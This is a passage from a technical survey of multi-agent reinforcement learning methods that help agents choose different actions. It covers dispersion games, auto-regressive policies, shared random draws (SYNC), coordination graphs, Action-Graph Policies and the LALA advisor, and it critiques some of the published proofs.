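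In Gan's strategy, the sender computes a random yes-or-no check on its message in each round. It chooses the receiver's arm for one answer and a different arm for the other. If the receiver gets a positive reward, nobody else chose its arm, so it learns the result of that check. It learns nothing from a zero reward. After enough positive rewards, the receiver can work out the whole message. The adversary can block the messages by setting rewards to zero, but the best possible team would also earn little in those rounds, so the delay adds little regret.

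Gan removed a theoretical obstacle, but the method is impractical. The players need distinct numbers and a common table whose size grows roughly like $T^{4.5}$. For 1,000 rounds, the table would have about 30 trillion entries, before logarithmic factors.

### Learning rules in dispersion games

Dispersion games, in which agents do best when they spread out evenly, don't involve searching for good arms. Grenager and colleagues compared several learning rules in repeated games with as many actions as agents, averaging over 1,000 trials. The table shows how the number of rounds until every agent had an action to itself grew with the number of agents.

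| Rule | What each agent must observe | Growth in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice in every round | whether the team has succeeded | exponential |
| Fictitious play | everyone's actions | exponential |
| Q-learning | number of agents on its own action | polynomial |
| Freeze | number of agents on its own action | linear |
| Basic simple strategy | number of agents on every action | logarithmic |

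In fictitious play, each agent assumes that the others choose with fixed probabilities, estimates these from past rounds and picks its best response. Because all agents responded to the same history, they often moved together and never separated. With small random errors added to the expected rewards, the agents always separated eventually, but slowly.

Q-learning did much better, but with two adjustments. Each agent's reward depended on how many others chose the same action, not on the team's result. The starting values were also set between the reward for being alone and the reward for sharing with one other agent. An agent that is alone therefore raises its estimate for that action and tends to stay, while an agent that collides lowers its estimate and tries another action.

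The freeze strategy is the same rule as Musical Chairs but predates it by more than a decade. Grenager and colleagues could prove only that its average time grows at most quadratically. In their experiments the growth was linear, which the bound of $4.5n$ rounds derived above confirms.

The basic simple strategy comes from Alpern and Reyniers' work on spatial dispersion. Their agents cannot communicate and have no names for the places, but after each round they see how many agents are at each place. An agent that is alone at its place stays there. Every other agent chooses uniformly among the places that don't hold exactly one agent, so it never disturbs agents that have already settled.

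The next table compares the average number of rounds, including the first draw, when there are as many places as agents. Alpern and Reyniers calculated the values for the basic simple strategy and for redrawing every time.

| Rule | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone redraws | 2 | 4.5 | 10.7 | 2,756 |
| Musical Chairs | 2 | 3.75 | 5.5 | 15.7 |
| Basic simple strategy | 2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

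With ten agents, letting each agent see which places are taken cuts the time by more than two thirds compared with Musical Chairs. Letting each agent remember that it has been alone in a place cuts the time far more, from thousands of rounds to about 16.

The basic simple strategy is optimal for two and three agents, but not for four. If two pairs each share a place and two places are empty, each agent does better by staying with probability one half and otherwise moving to an empty place. Grenager and colleagues, who built on this work, put the best probability of staying at 0.5118.

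Larger groups can make better use of chance differences. Suppose five identical agents draw from five places, and three land on one place and two on another. The uneven draw has split them into two groups that can follow different instructions. The three can choose among the three empty places while the two spread over the two places already in use. From here, this plan takes 2.4 more rounds on average, compared with 3.5 for the simple strategy.

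Agents sometimes don't need to draw at all. Alpern and Reyniers consider three agents and three places in a circle, where each agent can use only its own place and the next one. An agent that shares a place moves if its other place is empty and otherwise stays. With this rule, the agents fully disperse in one step from any starting position.

Some agents have to stay idle if there are more agents than resources. In Cigler and Faltings's *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, agents whose transmissions collide each give up their channel with a fixed probability. An idle agent watches a random channel and takes it in the next round if it was free. For a single channel, the average time until exactly one agent uses it grows at most logarithmically with the number of agents. To share the channel fairly, the agents can learn who transmits for each value of a common signal,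 such as a clock, so one agent might transmit at even times and another at odd times.

### What deep reinforcement learning can use

Agents with neural networks could follow these rules too, even if they shared one network. The limit on identical policies applies only to a single choice from the same input. After the first round, agents that were alone and agents that collided have different histories, so the same network can output "stay" for one and "draw again" for another. But agents that have just collided may still have identical inputs, so they must sample their next action. Under greedy execution, they would choose the same one again.

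The agents also need several attempts. A single round of the XOR game allows only one, while the navigation task of Jin and colleagues allows 30 steps. Each failed attempt in the navigation task adds travel time, so the robots benefit from separating before they have gone far in the same direction.

An agent must also be able to tell whether it collided. Suppose two of ten agents collide and the team reward is all or nothing. All ten receive 0, and if they all draw again, the eight that did not collide give up good actions, so the team is choosing at random in every round. With a team reward that counts covered targets, the agents can tell that a target is empty, but not which of them should move.

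't Hoen and Bohte (2003), in *COllective INtelligence with Task Assignment*, tested how different rewards affect Q-learning agents in dispersion games. With a team reward, ten agents reached about 70% of the maximum and larger teams about 65%, hardly more than the 63% to 65% that random choice achieves. Agents that each received their own reward reached about 80%. When 't Hoen and Bohte also penalised agents for choosing a task that others had chosen, teams of up to 1,000 spread out successfully. Learning was much faster when one of the colliding agents received the reward and only the others a penalty, because the colliding agents then had different reasons to stay or leave.

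Finally, both methods require some memory. In random orthogonalisation, an agent needs only its last action and whether it collided, which a designer can add to the network's input. In Musical Chairs, an agent also needs to remember whether it has ever been alone on an arm. A network without memory cannot determine this from the last round, because when a settled agent and an unsettled one collide on the same arm, both have the same last action and collision result.

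Agents don't always learn to use this information. In the game by Tessera and colleagues, 16 agents with separate networks saw everyone's previous actions but did no better than chance. With the simple strategy, they would have averaged roughly 0.9 over the ten rounds instead of 0.64.

In a task with many states, agents that settle each state separately have to repeat the process in every one. Ten agents using Musical Chairs would need about 15,700 rounds to settle 1,000 states, if all states came up equally often and the agents could stop visiting each state once it was settled. A neural network can carry a division over to similar states, but a change that resolves a collision in one state may then cause a new collision in another.

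## Choosing in turn or with information about the others

Agents that redraw after a collision lose time steps, and in a task with a single choice they cannot redraw at all. They can avoid the collision if each knows something about its teammates before it acts, such as what they observe or which actions they have already chosen. This requires communication during execution, so the agents no longer act only on their own information.

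### Choosing one after another

With an auto-regressive policy, the agents decide in some order, and each sees the actions that earlier agents have chosen. If the agents are numbered in the order in which they decide, the probability of a joint action is

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid o_1)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2, a_1) \cdots \pi_n(a_n \mid o_n, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}),$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $\pi_i$ is its policy, which also takes the earlier agents' actions as input. Language models generate text in the same way, predicting each word from the words before it. The agents can still act at the same moment, since only their decisions come in turn.

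In the three-agent permutation game, agent 1 can choose each action with probability 1/3. If it chooses action 2, agent 2 sees this and chooses action 1 or 3 with probability 1/2 each. If agent 2 chooses action 3, agent 3 takes action 1. The joint action (2, 3, 1) therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6, and so does each of the other five permutations. The team always earns the reward, compared with 22% of the time if the agents choose independently and uniformly.

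The agents can do this even if they share one network and have no agent numbers. The order of decisions breaks the symmetry because the network's input includes the earlier actions. Agent 1 gets an empty list, agent 2 a list with one action and agent 3 a list with two. Greedy execution also works, because the first agent takes its preferred action and the others avoid it. Each agent needs only three outputs, whereas a central controller that scored every joint action would need 27.

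Fu and colleagues use the permutation game to compare how many solutions each kind of policy can cover. They measure this with the entropy of the joint policy, $-\sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi(\mathbf{a}) \ln \pi(\mathbf{a})$, which is zero if the team always takes the same joint action. According to their theorem, an optimal independent policy has entropy 0, while an optimal auto-regressive policy can reach $\ln(n!)$, which is $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ for three agents.

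The zero arises because independent agents that never collide cannot give the same action a positive probability. With $n$ agents and $n$ actions, each agent therefore has exactly one action available, and none of them randomises.

To reach $\ln(n!)$, the $i$-th agent chooses uniformly among the $n-i+1$ actions that are still free. The published proof has $1/(n-i)$ instead of $1/(n-i+1)$, which must be a misprint. With three agents, it would give agent 1 three actions with probability 1/2 each, and the last agent's probability would require a division by zero. With the correct denominator, each permutation has probability

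$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{n-1} \cdots \frac{1}{1} = \frac{1}{n!}.$$

The proof's example of an optimal independent policy is also wrong, because it assigns the same action to every agent except the last, which creates a conflict when there are three or more agents. The theorem holds despite both errors.

A team that always plays (1, 2, 3) earns as much as one that alternates among all six permutations, so higher entropy doesn't mean higher reward. Fu and colleagues trained auto-regressive and separate policies on the four-agent game, where 24 of the 256 joint actions win, and both kinds learned to win. Over 1,000 evaluation episodes, the auto-regressive policy produced all 24 winning joint actions, while the separate policies produced only one.

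Preserving several solutions was harder in Bridge, where two agents must swap places across a narrow bridge. At every step, the researchers drew a new order for the agents to choose their actions. They used attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each part of the input, to combine an agent's observation with the earlier actions. They also trained every partial policy (the first agent's alone, the first two agents' together, and so on) on the full team reward. The table gives the entropy when both agents stand at the ends of the bridge. Choosing between the two crossing orders with equal probability would give $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

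| Training | Entropy | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate policies | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Auto-regressive, all techniques | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Without training partial policies | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Without random order | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Without attention | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In StarCraft, Fu and colleagues saw auto-regressive policies use tactics that they never saw from independent ones. In a battle of three units against five, the three spread out across the map so that each faced only one or two enemies. In another battle, two marines took turns firing, and their single opponent kept turning from one to the other without reaching either. These examples come from watching the games, not from measuring reward. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that auto-regressive policies learn more slowly than independent ones, especially in large teams, and recommend them mainly when reward isn't the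 only goal.

### The Multi-Agent Transformer and the order of decisions

Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, used a similar idea to pursue higher rewards. Their Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) produces a list of actions from a list of observations, much as a translation model produces one sentence from another. An encoder processes all agents' observations together, and a decoder then outputs one agent's action at a time, using the actions it has already produced.

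The method builds on the advantage decomposition by Kuba and colleagues, which splits the gain from a joint action into one term per agent, each conditioned on the earlier agents' actions. If every agent finds an action with a positive term, the joint action is better than the team's current average. For ten agents with ten actions each, this requires comparing 100 individual actions instead of ten billion joint ones. The network can process all agents at once during training, because the recorded data already contains the earlier agents' actions, but it has to produce actions one by one during execution.

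The researchers compared MAT with MAT-Dec, a variant in which each agent chooses without seeing the others' actions. Of 15 StarCraft maps, MAT won more often on ten, and both won every battle on the other five. The largest difference was on a map with 25 marines, where MAT won every battle and MAT-Dec won 86.9%. However, MAT-Dec also learned its value estimates differently, so seeing the others' actions may not explain the whole gap. StarCraft units also often benefit from attacking the same enemy, so the results don't measure how many action conflicts MAT prevented.

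*ACE* (2022) applied sequential decisions to Q-learning to try to reduce non-stationarity, the problem that each agent's best action changes while its teammates learn. Each agent considers the earlier agents' actions when it chooses, and it learns the value of its own action from how the later agents respond.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the order in which agents decide as a central design choice in MAT, because early agents influence later ones. *AOAD-MAT* (2025) extends MAT by predicting which agent should decide next, but the designer still has to set the first agent in advance.

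The order matters most when agents have private information. Take the earlier example of a robot that can reach only one of two targets because of a fault, and suppose only that robot knows which one. If it decides first, its teammate sees the choice and takes the other target. If the teammate decides first, it has to guess, and half the time it takes the only target the faulty robot can reach. Either order could work with MAT's encoder, which combines all observations before any agent decides.

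Deciding in turn also takes time. If each decision and the message about it take 20 milliseconds, a team of ten needs 0.2 seconds and a team of 100 needs two seconds, by which time the robots may have moved. Lost messages can bring the conflicts back. In the permutation game, the last agent should have one free action. If it misses one earlier agent's message, two actions look free, and it collides half the time.

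### Drawing a plan together

Agents can also coordinate by sharing a random draw, without seeing each other's actions. Suppose two agents want to play each of the two solutions of the XOR game half the time. They need the joint probabilities on the left, where rows are agent 1's actions and columns are agent 2's. If each agent tosses its own coin, they get the probabilities on the right.

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}$$

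In both matrices, each agent takes each action half the time, so the agents' individual frequencies don't distinguish them. Independent draws can't produce the left matrix. Independent draws give entries of the form $p_i q_j$, so the product of the entries on each diagonal must be the same, since $(p_1q_1)(p_2q_2) = (p_1q_2)(p_2q_1)$. In the left matrix, the products are 0 and 1/4.

But the left matrix is an average of two matrices that separate policies can produce:

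$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Jain, Weihs and colleagues (2020), in *A Cordial Sync*, turned this into a method called SYNC. Each agent has several policies, one for each of $m$ plans. The agents first exchange short messages, from which they all compute the same probabilities $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$ for the plans. They then draw a plan with a shared stream of random numbers, so they all get the same one, and each draws its own action from its policy for that plan. The joint policy is

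$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_{i,j}(a_i).$$

To set up the shared stream, the agents only have to exchange random seeds once and add them up.

Two agents can represent any joint policy with as many plans as there are actions, but larger teams can need far more. To play all permutations equally often without a collision, $n$ agents need $n!$ plans, because an independent policy avoids collisions only if it always plays the same permutation. Ten agents would need about 3.6 million plans, while an auto-regressive policy needs only ten outputs per agent.

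A shared draw doesn't by itself give the agents different roles. If both agents had the same policy within each plan, they would still collide at least half the time in the XOR game. Jain and colleagues avoid this by giving each agent's network an input that identifies the agent.

### Carrying furniture with SYNC

Jain and colleagues tested SYNC on simulated agents that carry a television through a living room. Each agent has 13 actions, but only 16 of the 169 possible pairs of actions are compatible at any time. Some of these pairs require agreement, such as pushing the television in the same direction, while others require different actions, such as one agent standing still while the other changes its position.

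The table gives the share of trials in which the agents reached the goal. The agents communicate in all three methods except the central controller, which receives every agent's observations.

| Task | Independent draws | SYNC | Central controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents, camera images | 32.8% | 58.7% | 64.8% |
| Two agents, grid map | 69.4% | 76.2% | 81.8% |
| Three agents, grid map | 0% | 57.8% | 35.2% |

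With camera images, the agents' policies gave incompatible action pairs a total probability of 65% under independent draws and 31% under SYNC. The central controller did worse than SYNC with three agents, probably because its output layer needs more than a million weights for the 2,197 joint actions and learns slowly. In an easier task, where the agents had to coordinate only to lift the television at the end, SYNC did not improve the success rate.

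Part of the gain comes from CORDIAL, an extra loss that Jain and colleagues used to train SYNC and the central controller. It rewards policies that spread their probability over the compatible pairs. Without it, SYNC succeeded in 48.8% of trials with camera images, so the shared draw accounts for about 16 of the 26 percentage points and CORDIAL for the other ten.

Adding the same loss to independent draws reduced their success from 32.8% to 9.9%. The XOR game shows how this can happen. If the agents take action 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the loss is

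$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\ln p(1-q) + \ln (1-p)q\Big] = -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\ln p + \ln(1-p) + \ln q + \ln(1-q)\Big],$$

where $\beta$ sets its weight. It is lowest at $p = q = 1/2$, so it pushes both agents towards separate coin tosses, much like the entropy bonus discussed earlier. With SYNC, the agents can instead give each of the two good pairs a probability of one half.

### When one fixed division is enough

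A fully cooperative team doesn't need a shared draw to reach its maximal reward. Suppose the agents receive a shared random number $z$ that has no connection to the task. For each value of $z$, they follow some set of separate policies with expected reward $J(z)$. Their overall reward is the average of these values, so

$$\sum_z P(z)\,J(z) \le \max_z J(z).$$

The team can therefore do at least as well by always using the policies for the best value of $z$. This holds even if the agents have private observations, provided they can carry out different policies. In the XOR game, always playing (1, 2) earns as much as alternating between (1, 2) and (2, 1).

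SYNC probably helped with the television because it let the agents draw a plan together, so they could try each plan properly while they were still learning. When agents are undecided between two plans, independent draws often combine one agent's part of the first with the other's part of the second.

An opponent changes the result, because a predictable team is easier to beat. Jain and colleagues give the example of two agents playing rock-paper-scissors as a team against an opponent who knows their policies but not their random draws. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the team loses if its agents choose different moves. If the agents share a random draw, they can both play the same move, with each move equally likely, and score 0 on average. With separate draws, their best average score is −0.657.

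The same happens when agents have to choose differently. Suppose two guards watch three doors, and an intruder who knows their policies picks the door they watch least. With a shared draw, the guards can take each pair of doors equally often, so every door has a guard two thirds of the time. With separate draws, they can cover the least-watched door at most 61.8% of the time. They achieve this when guard 1 takes door 1 with probability 0.618 and door 2 otherwise, and guard 2 takes door 3 with probability 0.618 and door 2 otherwise. They then meet at door 2 in about 15% of rounds.

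Designers may also want variety, and Fu and colleagues mention exploration and learning to work with new partners, including people, as reasons. But in an ordinary team task where agents can take different roles, one good division of roles is enough.

### Coordination graphs

If the best division depends on private observations, the agents need to share information. Coordination graphs provide one way to do this. Each agent is a point in the graph, and a line connects two agents if the value of one's action depends on the other's. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, trained neural networks to estimate these values. Apart from scaling factors, the value of a joint action is

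$$Q(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i f_i(a_i) + \sum_{\{i,j\}} f_{ij}(a_i, a_j).$$

This is the kind of pairwise value that Castellini and colleagues tested in dispersion games. To find a good joint action, neighbouring agents send each other messages. Agent $i$ tells agent $j$ how well it could do for each of $j$'s actions:

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i}\Big[f_i(a_i) + f_{ij}(a_i, a_j) + \sum_{k \ne j} \mu_{ki}(a_i)\Big].$$

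The sum covers the messages from $i$'s other neighbours. After several rounds, each agent takes the action with the highest total of its own value and the incoming messages.

In the XOR game, let $f_{12}$ be 1 if the actions differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose agent 1 has a preference for action 1, worth 0.1. Its message to agent 2 is then 1 for agent 2's action 1 and 1.1 for action 2, so agent 2 takes action 2. Agent 2's message is 1 for both of agent 1's actions, so agent 1 follows its preference and takes action 1.

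Without that preference, both messages are 1 for both actions, so each agent faces a tie. If both break it by taking the first action on the list, they collide. Giving both agents the same preference doesn't help, because agent 2's own 0.1 for action 1 then cancels the advantage that agent 1's message gives action 2. The messages lead the agents to different actions only if the agents' values differ or they break ties differently.

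Message passing takes far less computation than a full search. For ten agents with ten actions each and every pair connected, one round takes about 9,000 operations, while a full search must consider ten billion joint actions. But message passing is guaranteed to settle on the best joint action only if the graph has no cycles, and connecting every pair in a team of three or more creates cycles.

In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) used such messages for teams of three to ten agents that had to cover landmarks without bumping into each other. During training, they added random noise to the pairwise values before the agents exchanged messages, so that all agents explored using the same altered values. Such noise can also break ties.

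Even with messages, several agents headed for the same landmark when collisions barely affected the estimated values. Messages help agents find a joint action with a high estimated value, but they can't correct estimates that overvalue sharing a landmark.

*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) removes the explicit search. Its method, DICG, uses attention to learn from the observations how strongly to connect each pair of agents. A neural network then passes information along these connections and computes the agents' values or actions directly.

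### Action-Graph Policies

Action-Graph Policies (AGP), the method by Gupta and colleagues, also pass information through attention, but between actions instead of agents. The graph has one node for every action of every agent, so six agents with two actions each give 12 nodes.

For agent $i$ and action $a$, a shared encoder $\phi$ combines the agent's observation with the action:

$$\mathbf{x}_a^i = \phi(o_i, a).$$

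Each node then receives a weighted average of the information at all nodes,

$$\mathbf{h}_a^i = \sum_{j,b} w_{(i,a),(j,b)}\,\mathbf{x}_b^j.$$

The network learns the weights $w$, which can connect, for instance, one agent's option to ascend with every other agent's. In the experiments, the network repeats this step once and uses four sets of weights in parallel. Each agent then averages the results over its own actions to get its coordination context $\kappa_i$. It estimates the value of each action from its observation and context, $Q_i(o_i, \kappa_i, a)$, and takes the one with the highest estimate.

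All agents can do this at the same time, so AGP doesn't need to put them in order or make them wait for teammates' choices. An agent's context reflects what its teammates observe and could do, but not what they have chosen. The agents must still exchange their observations, or encoded versions of them, at every step. The computation grows with the square of the number of nodes. Each attention step compares 144 pairs of nodes for six agents with two actions each, and 10,000 pairs for ten agents with ten actions each.

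The main test, Top-K selection, is the game described earlier in which six agents each receive a private random number between 0 and 1. The team earns 1 if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act, and −1 otherwise. AGP succeeded in 95.7% of episodes. The other methods' success rates ranged from 23.2% for QMIX to 45.0% for DCG, the coordination-graph method by Böhmer and colleagues.

Gupta and colleagues also tried a version of the task with an extra penalty of 0.5 if two agents with numbers less than 0.1 apart both act. AGP again succeeded about 96% of the time, while the other methods did worse than before. The penalty doesn't change the best choice, because the correct pair still earns at least 0.5 and every other choice earns −1 or less. It makes the task harder to learn but doesn't require a different kind of coordination.

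AGP's performance fell to the level of the other methods when the researchers removed all connections between different agents' actions, and also when they removed the graph altogether. A version that adjusted action probabilities instead of learning values did about as well as the original. AGP also got the highest final reward in six standard tasks with moving agents, although some of these tasks include opponents and none tests the need to choose different actions on its own.

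### Shared information or action nodes

Gupta and colleagues attribute AGP's advantage to a limit on independent policies, the 32.9% mentioned earlier. They calculate it as

$$\binom{6}{2}\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\left(\tfrac23\right)^4 \approx 0.329.$$

This is the probability that exactly two agents act if each acts with probability 1/3. The agents can reach it if each acts whenever its own number is above 2/3, because if exactly two numbers are above 2/3, they are the two highest.

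As with the drones, the limit holds only if all agents follow the same rule. If any two agents could act, a fixed pair would always succeed. In Top-K selection, a fixed pair is the right one in only one of 15 episodes, so the difficulty comes from the private numbers. An agent that sees only its own number, 0.8, can't know whether two teammates have higher numbers, however well it has learned.

AGP gives the agents this information. Once an agent's context reflects all six numbers, the agent can act if at most one teammate has a higher number, without coordinating its random draws with anyone. Under most of the other methods, agents had to choose without knowing their teammates' numbers, so the comparison mainly shows the value of communication.

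The limit doesn't apply to DCG, because its agents exchange messages. Gupta and colleagues instead attribute DCG's 45% to random policies, chance and the effects of centralised training. Random policies can't be the reason, because the researchers evaluated all methods under greedy execution.

The experiments that removed parts of AGP don't settle whether the action nodes matter either. Cutting the connections between agents removes both the graph structure and the teammates' information. A better test would give an ordinary network all six numbers and let each agent know which is its own. DICG comes closest to such a test, and its results stayed within the range of the other methods. If its agents also shared information during execution, this result would be some evidence for action nodes.

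### Problems in the proofs

Several of the paper's proofs don't support its claim that independent policies are the obstacle. To show that such policies can miss the maximum, Gupta and colleagues use a game with a hidden state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two agents earn a reward only if both their choices match the hidden state. Independent policies succeed at most half the time, but so does any policy that can't observe the state, including a central controller's.

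According to the next theorem, value decomposition can identify the best joint action and still fail to carry it out. In the example, both agents prefer action 1 by their individual values, but a pairwise term makes (0, 0) the best joint action, worth 3, ahead of (1, 1), worth 2. Agents that ignore the pairwise term choose (1, 1), but agents in a coordination graph would take it into account. With the messages described above, each agent would value action 0 at 3 and action 1 at 2, so the team would choose (0, 0). Separate policies can also play (0, 0) every time. Böhmer and colleagues note that even a sum of individual values can represent any deterministic joint policy.

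Another proof uses a game that rewards the agents when an even number of them take action 1 to show that pairwise values can't represent every reward. It contains a sign error and gives −2 for a quantity that should be 4, but the result stands because the proof only needs a nonzero value. However, independent agents can solve this game too, if all of them take action 0.

The paper's central theorem is that AGP can represent every independent policy and some others. The proof of the second part uses a game in which two agents must match, but the example fails because independent agents can match by always choosing 0. Top-K selection would have been a valid example. The theorem is still true when agents have private observations, because AGP lets one agent's action depend on what another observes.

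A further theorem concerns a game in which exactly one of $N$ agents must act. The target is a joint policy that picks each agent equally often, and the proof measures how far independent policies are from it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are the same. Gupta and colleagues state that the divergence is at least $\ln N$, but their own calculation gives a minimum of

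$$-(N-1)\ln\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

The minimum equals $\ln 2$ for two agents. For six, it is 0.91, compared with $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, and it stays below 1 for any team size. Independent policies do differ from the target, but with more than two agents the difference can be smaller than the theorem's value. They can also earn the full reward, since agent 1 can act every time.

The same proof assumes that AGP can match the target exactly by using the contexts to pick a random agent. But the paper's network computes the contexts from the observations, without any random draw. In this game, all observations are constant, so the contexts are too, and the agents choose independently. AGP would need a shared random number, as in SYNC, to reproduce the target.

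### Agents with identical observations

AGP also doesn't separate agents whose observations are the same. All agents share the encoder and the value network, and the paper doesn't mention an agent number as an input. In the XOR game, where there is nothing to observe, the two agents' nodes for a given action start with the same information. Attention changes them in the same way, so the agents end up with identical contexts and values. Under greedy execution they take the same action, unless they break a tie differently. If they sample their actions, they succeed at most half the time, like any other agents with a shared policy.

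In Top-K selection, the random numbers prevent this problem because two agents almost never receive exactly the same one. Close numbers may still cause errors. The second- and third-highest of six numbers are less than 0.0073 apart in about 4.3% of episodes, as often as AGP failed. The network's limited precision could therefore explain all of AGP's failures, though the experiments don't test this.

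Including the agent's number in each observation would remove the tie. Giving each agent a fresh random number at every step, as Patil and colleagues do, would also remove it. With random numbers, the XOR game becomes Top-K selection with two agents, one of which should act.

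## A central advisor used only during training

Coordination graphs and Action-Graph Policies need messages at every step, even after training. If agents can't communicate after training, a central network can still help them while they learn. Jin and colleagues used this idea in LALA (Learning to Advise and Learning from Advice). During training, a central advisor network takes in the action probabilities of all agents and outputs revised ones with fewer conflicts. The agents learn to match this advice while also learning from reward. After training, each agent runs only its own network.

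### Turning choices into advice

LALA's agents learn action values $Q(a)$, which the method converts into probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$. After every training episode, LALA builds a graph in which each node holds one agent's action probabilities at one time step. Lines connect different agents at the same step, where conflicts can arise. Other lines connect each agent to itself one step earlier and later, because an agent that keeps switching targets wastes time. Ten agents in a 30-step episode produce 300 nodes, with 1,350 lines between agents and 290 along time.

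The advisor is a neural network that passes information between linked nodes. In each layer, a node receives the average of its teammates' features at the same step and, separately, the average of its own features one step before and after. The layer uses learned weights to combine both averages with the node's own features, and the last layer outputs the advised probabilities. With two layers, the advice for an agent at step 10 depends on the whole team's choices at steps 9 to 11 and on the agent's own choices at steps 8 and 12. A live controller couldn't use this method because it would need choices that haven't been made yet.

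The advisor's input contains no positions, distances or rewards. It shows that two agents favour target A, but it reflects what each would lose by going elsewhere only through the strength of their preferences. The advisor also applies the same weights at every node, so two agents with the same probabilities at every step get the same advice, and the advisor cannot separate them.

### The advisor's loss

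The advisor learns by minimising a sum of three terms over all nodes $v$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_v \Big[ \sum_{u \in T(v)} -\ln \sigma(\pi_v \cdot \pi_u) \;+ \sum_{w \in S(v)} -\ln \sigma(-\pi_v \cdot \pi_w) \;+\; I(v)\,\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_v \,\|\, \pi_v^{\text{agent}}) \Big].$$

Here $\pi_v$ is the advised policy at node $v$, $T(v)$ contains the same agent's neighbouring time steps, $S(v)$ contains the other agents at the same step, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The product $\pi_v \cdot \pi_w$ is the probability that two agents collide if they draw their actions independently.

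The second term penalises conflicts and equals $\ln(1+e^x)$, where $x$ is the collision probability. It is 1.31 when two agents are certain to choose the same action ($x = 1$) and 0.69 when they are certain to choose different actions ($x = 0$). The term never reaches zero, but this doesn't affect learning, because only differences in the loss matter.

The first term penalises switching. It equals $\ln(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is now the probability that the agent would choose the same action at both steps. The penalty is 0.31 if the agent is certain to repeat its action and 0.69 if it is certain to change.

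Resolving one step of conflict therefore has a benefit of 0.62, while each change of target has a penalty of 0.38. Redirecting an agent permanently is worthwhile even if it avoids only one step of conflict. Redirecting it temporarily takes two changes of target, with a total penalty of 0.76, so it is worthwhile only if it avoids at least two steps of conflict, which together have a benefit of 1.24.

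### Which agent yields

These two terms favour any stable division of the targets, however far the agents have to travel. The third term keeps the advice close to the policies of the most confident agents, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The switch $I(v)$ is 1 if the agent gives its most probable action a higher probability than every teammate does, and 0 otherwise.

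If agent 1's policy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and agent 2's is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), both agents favour action 1, but agent 1 gives it a higher probability. The third term therefore applies only to agent 1, and agent 2 has to yield.

This rule often picks the right agent. An agent's confidence grows with the gap between its action values, so a robot that would lose a lot by switching targets tends to keep its choice. But the agent that yields may not get its second choice. If the advice leaves agent 1's policy unchanged, agent 2 would collide with it 30% of the time on action 2 and 10% on action 3. The loss is therefore lowest if agent 2 takes action 3, although agent 2 gives action 2 a probability of 0.4 and action 3 only 0.1. The same holds if the advisor also adjusts agent 1's policy. In a real episode, the pressure to avoid switching could change the outcome.

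If both agents give their favourite action the same probability, neither counts as the most confident, so the third term applies to neither.

### Learning from the advice

The agents don't copy the advice directly. Each has a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the agent's choices from the advisor's. It receives a set of situations, together with either the agent's action probabilities or the advised ones, and outputs the probability $D$ that they are advice. Its loss is

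$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln D(\text{advice}) + \ln(1 - D(\text{agent}))\big].$$

The agent then minimises its usual reinforcement learning loss plus a second term with weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agent}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\ln(1 - D(\text{agent})).$$

The second term falls when the discriminator mistakes the agent's choices for advice, which pushes the agent towards the advised behaviour.

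The discriminator also trains the advisor. Jin and colleagues add $-\mu\,\mathbb{E}\ln D(\text{advice})$ to the advisor's loss, where $\mu$ is another weight, so the loss falls when the discriminator gives the advice a high score. They interpret a high score as a sign that the advice is better than the agent's policy. But the discriminator never receives rewards, so its score measures only how easily it can tell the two apart. The added term therefore makes the advice more distinctive, but not necessarily better.

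### The navigation experiment

Jin and colleagues tested LALA on their navigation task, where every agent must reach a different target within 30 steps. Each agent observes the positions of all targets and teammates, its teammates' previous positions and its own last action. All agents share one network, part of which predicts teammates' choices from their movements. During execution, each agent chooses the target with the highest value.

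The reward has three parts: −0.07 for each time step, −3 for a conflict and 0.05 for cooperation. The penalty for a single conflict is therefore larger than the total time penalty for a full 30-step episode, which is 2.1. All the methods compared used the same rewards, so the conflict penalty doesn't explain the differences between them.

The researchers trained each method for 20,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000, using three random seeds. The table gives the average success rate and the time until the last agent arrived, as a share of the 30 steps. Failed episodes count as 1.

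| Method | Success, 7 agents | Time, 7 agents | Success, 10 agents | Time, 10 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LALA | 0.930 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.516 |
| Without the discriminator term for the advisor | 0.890 | 0.408 | 0.520 | 0.667 |
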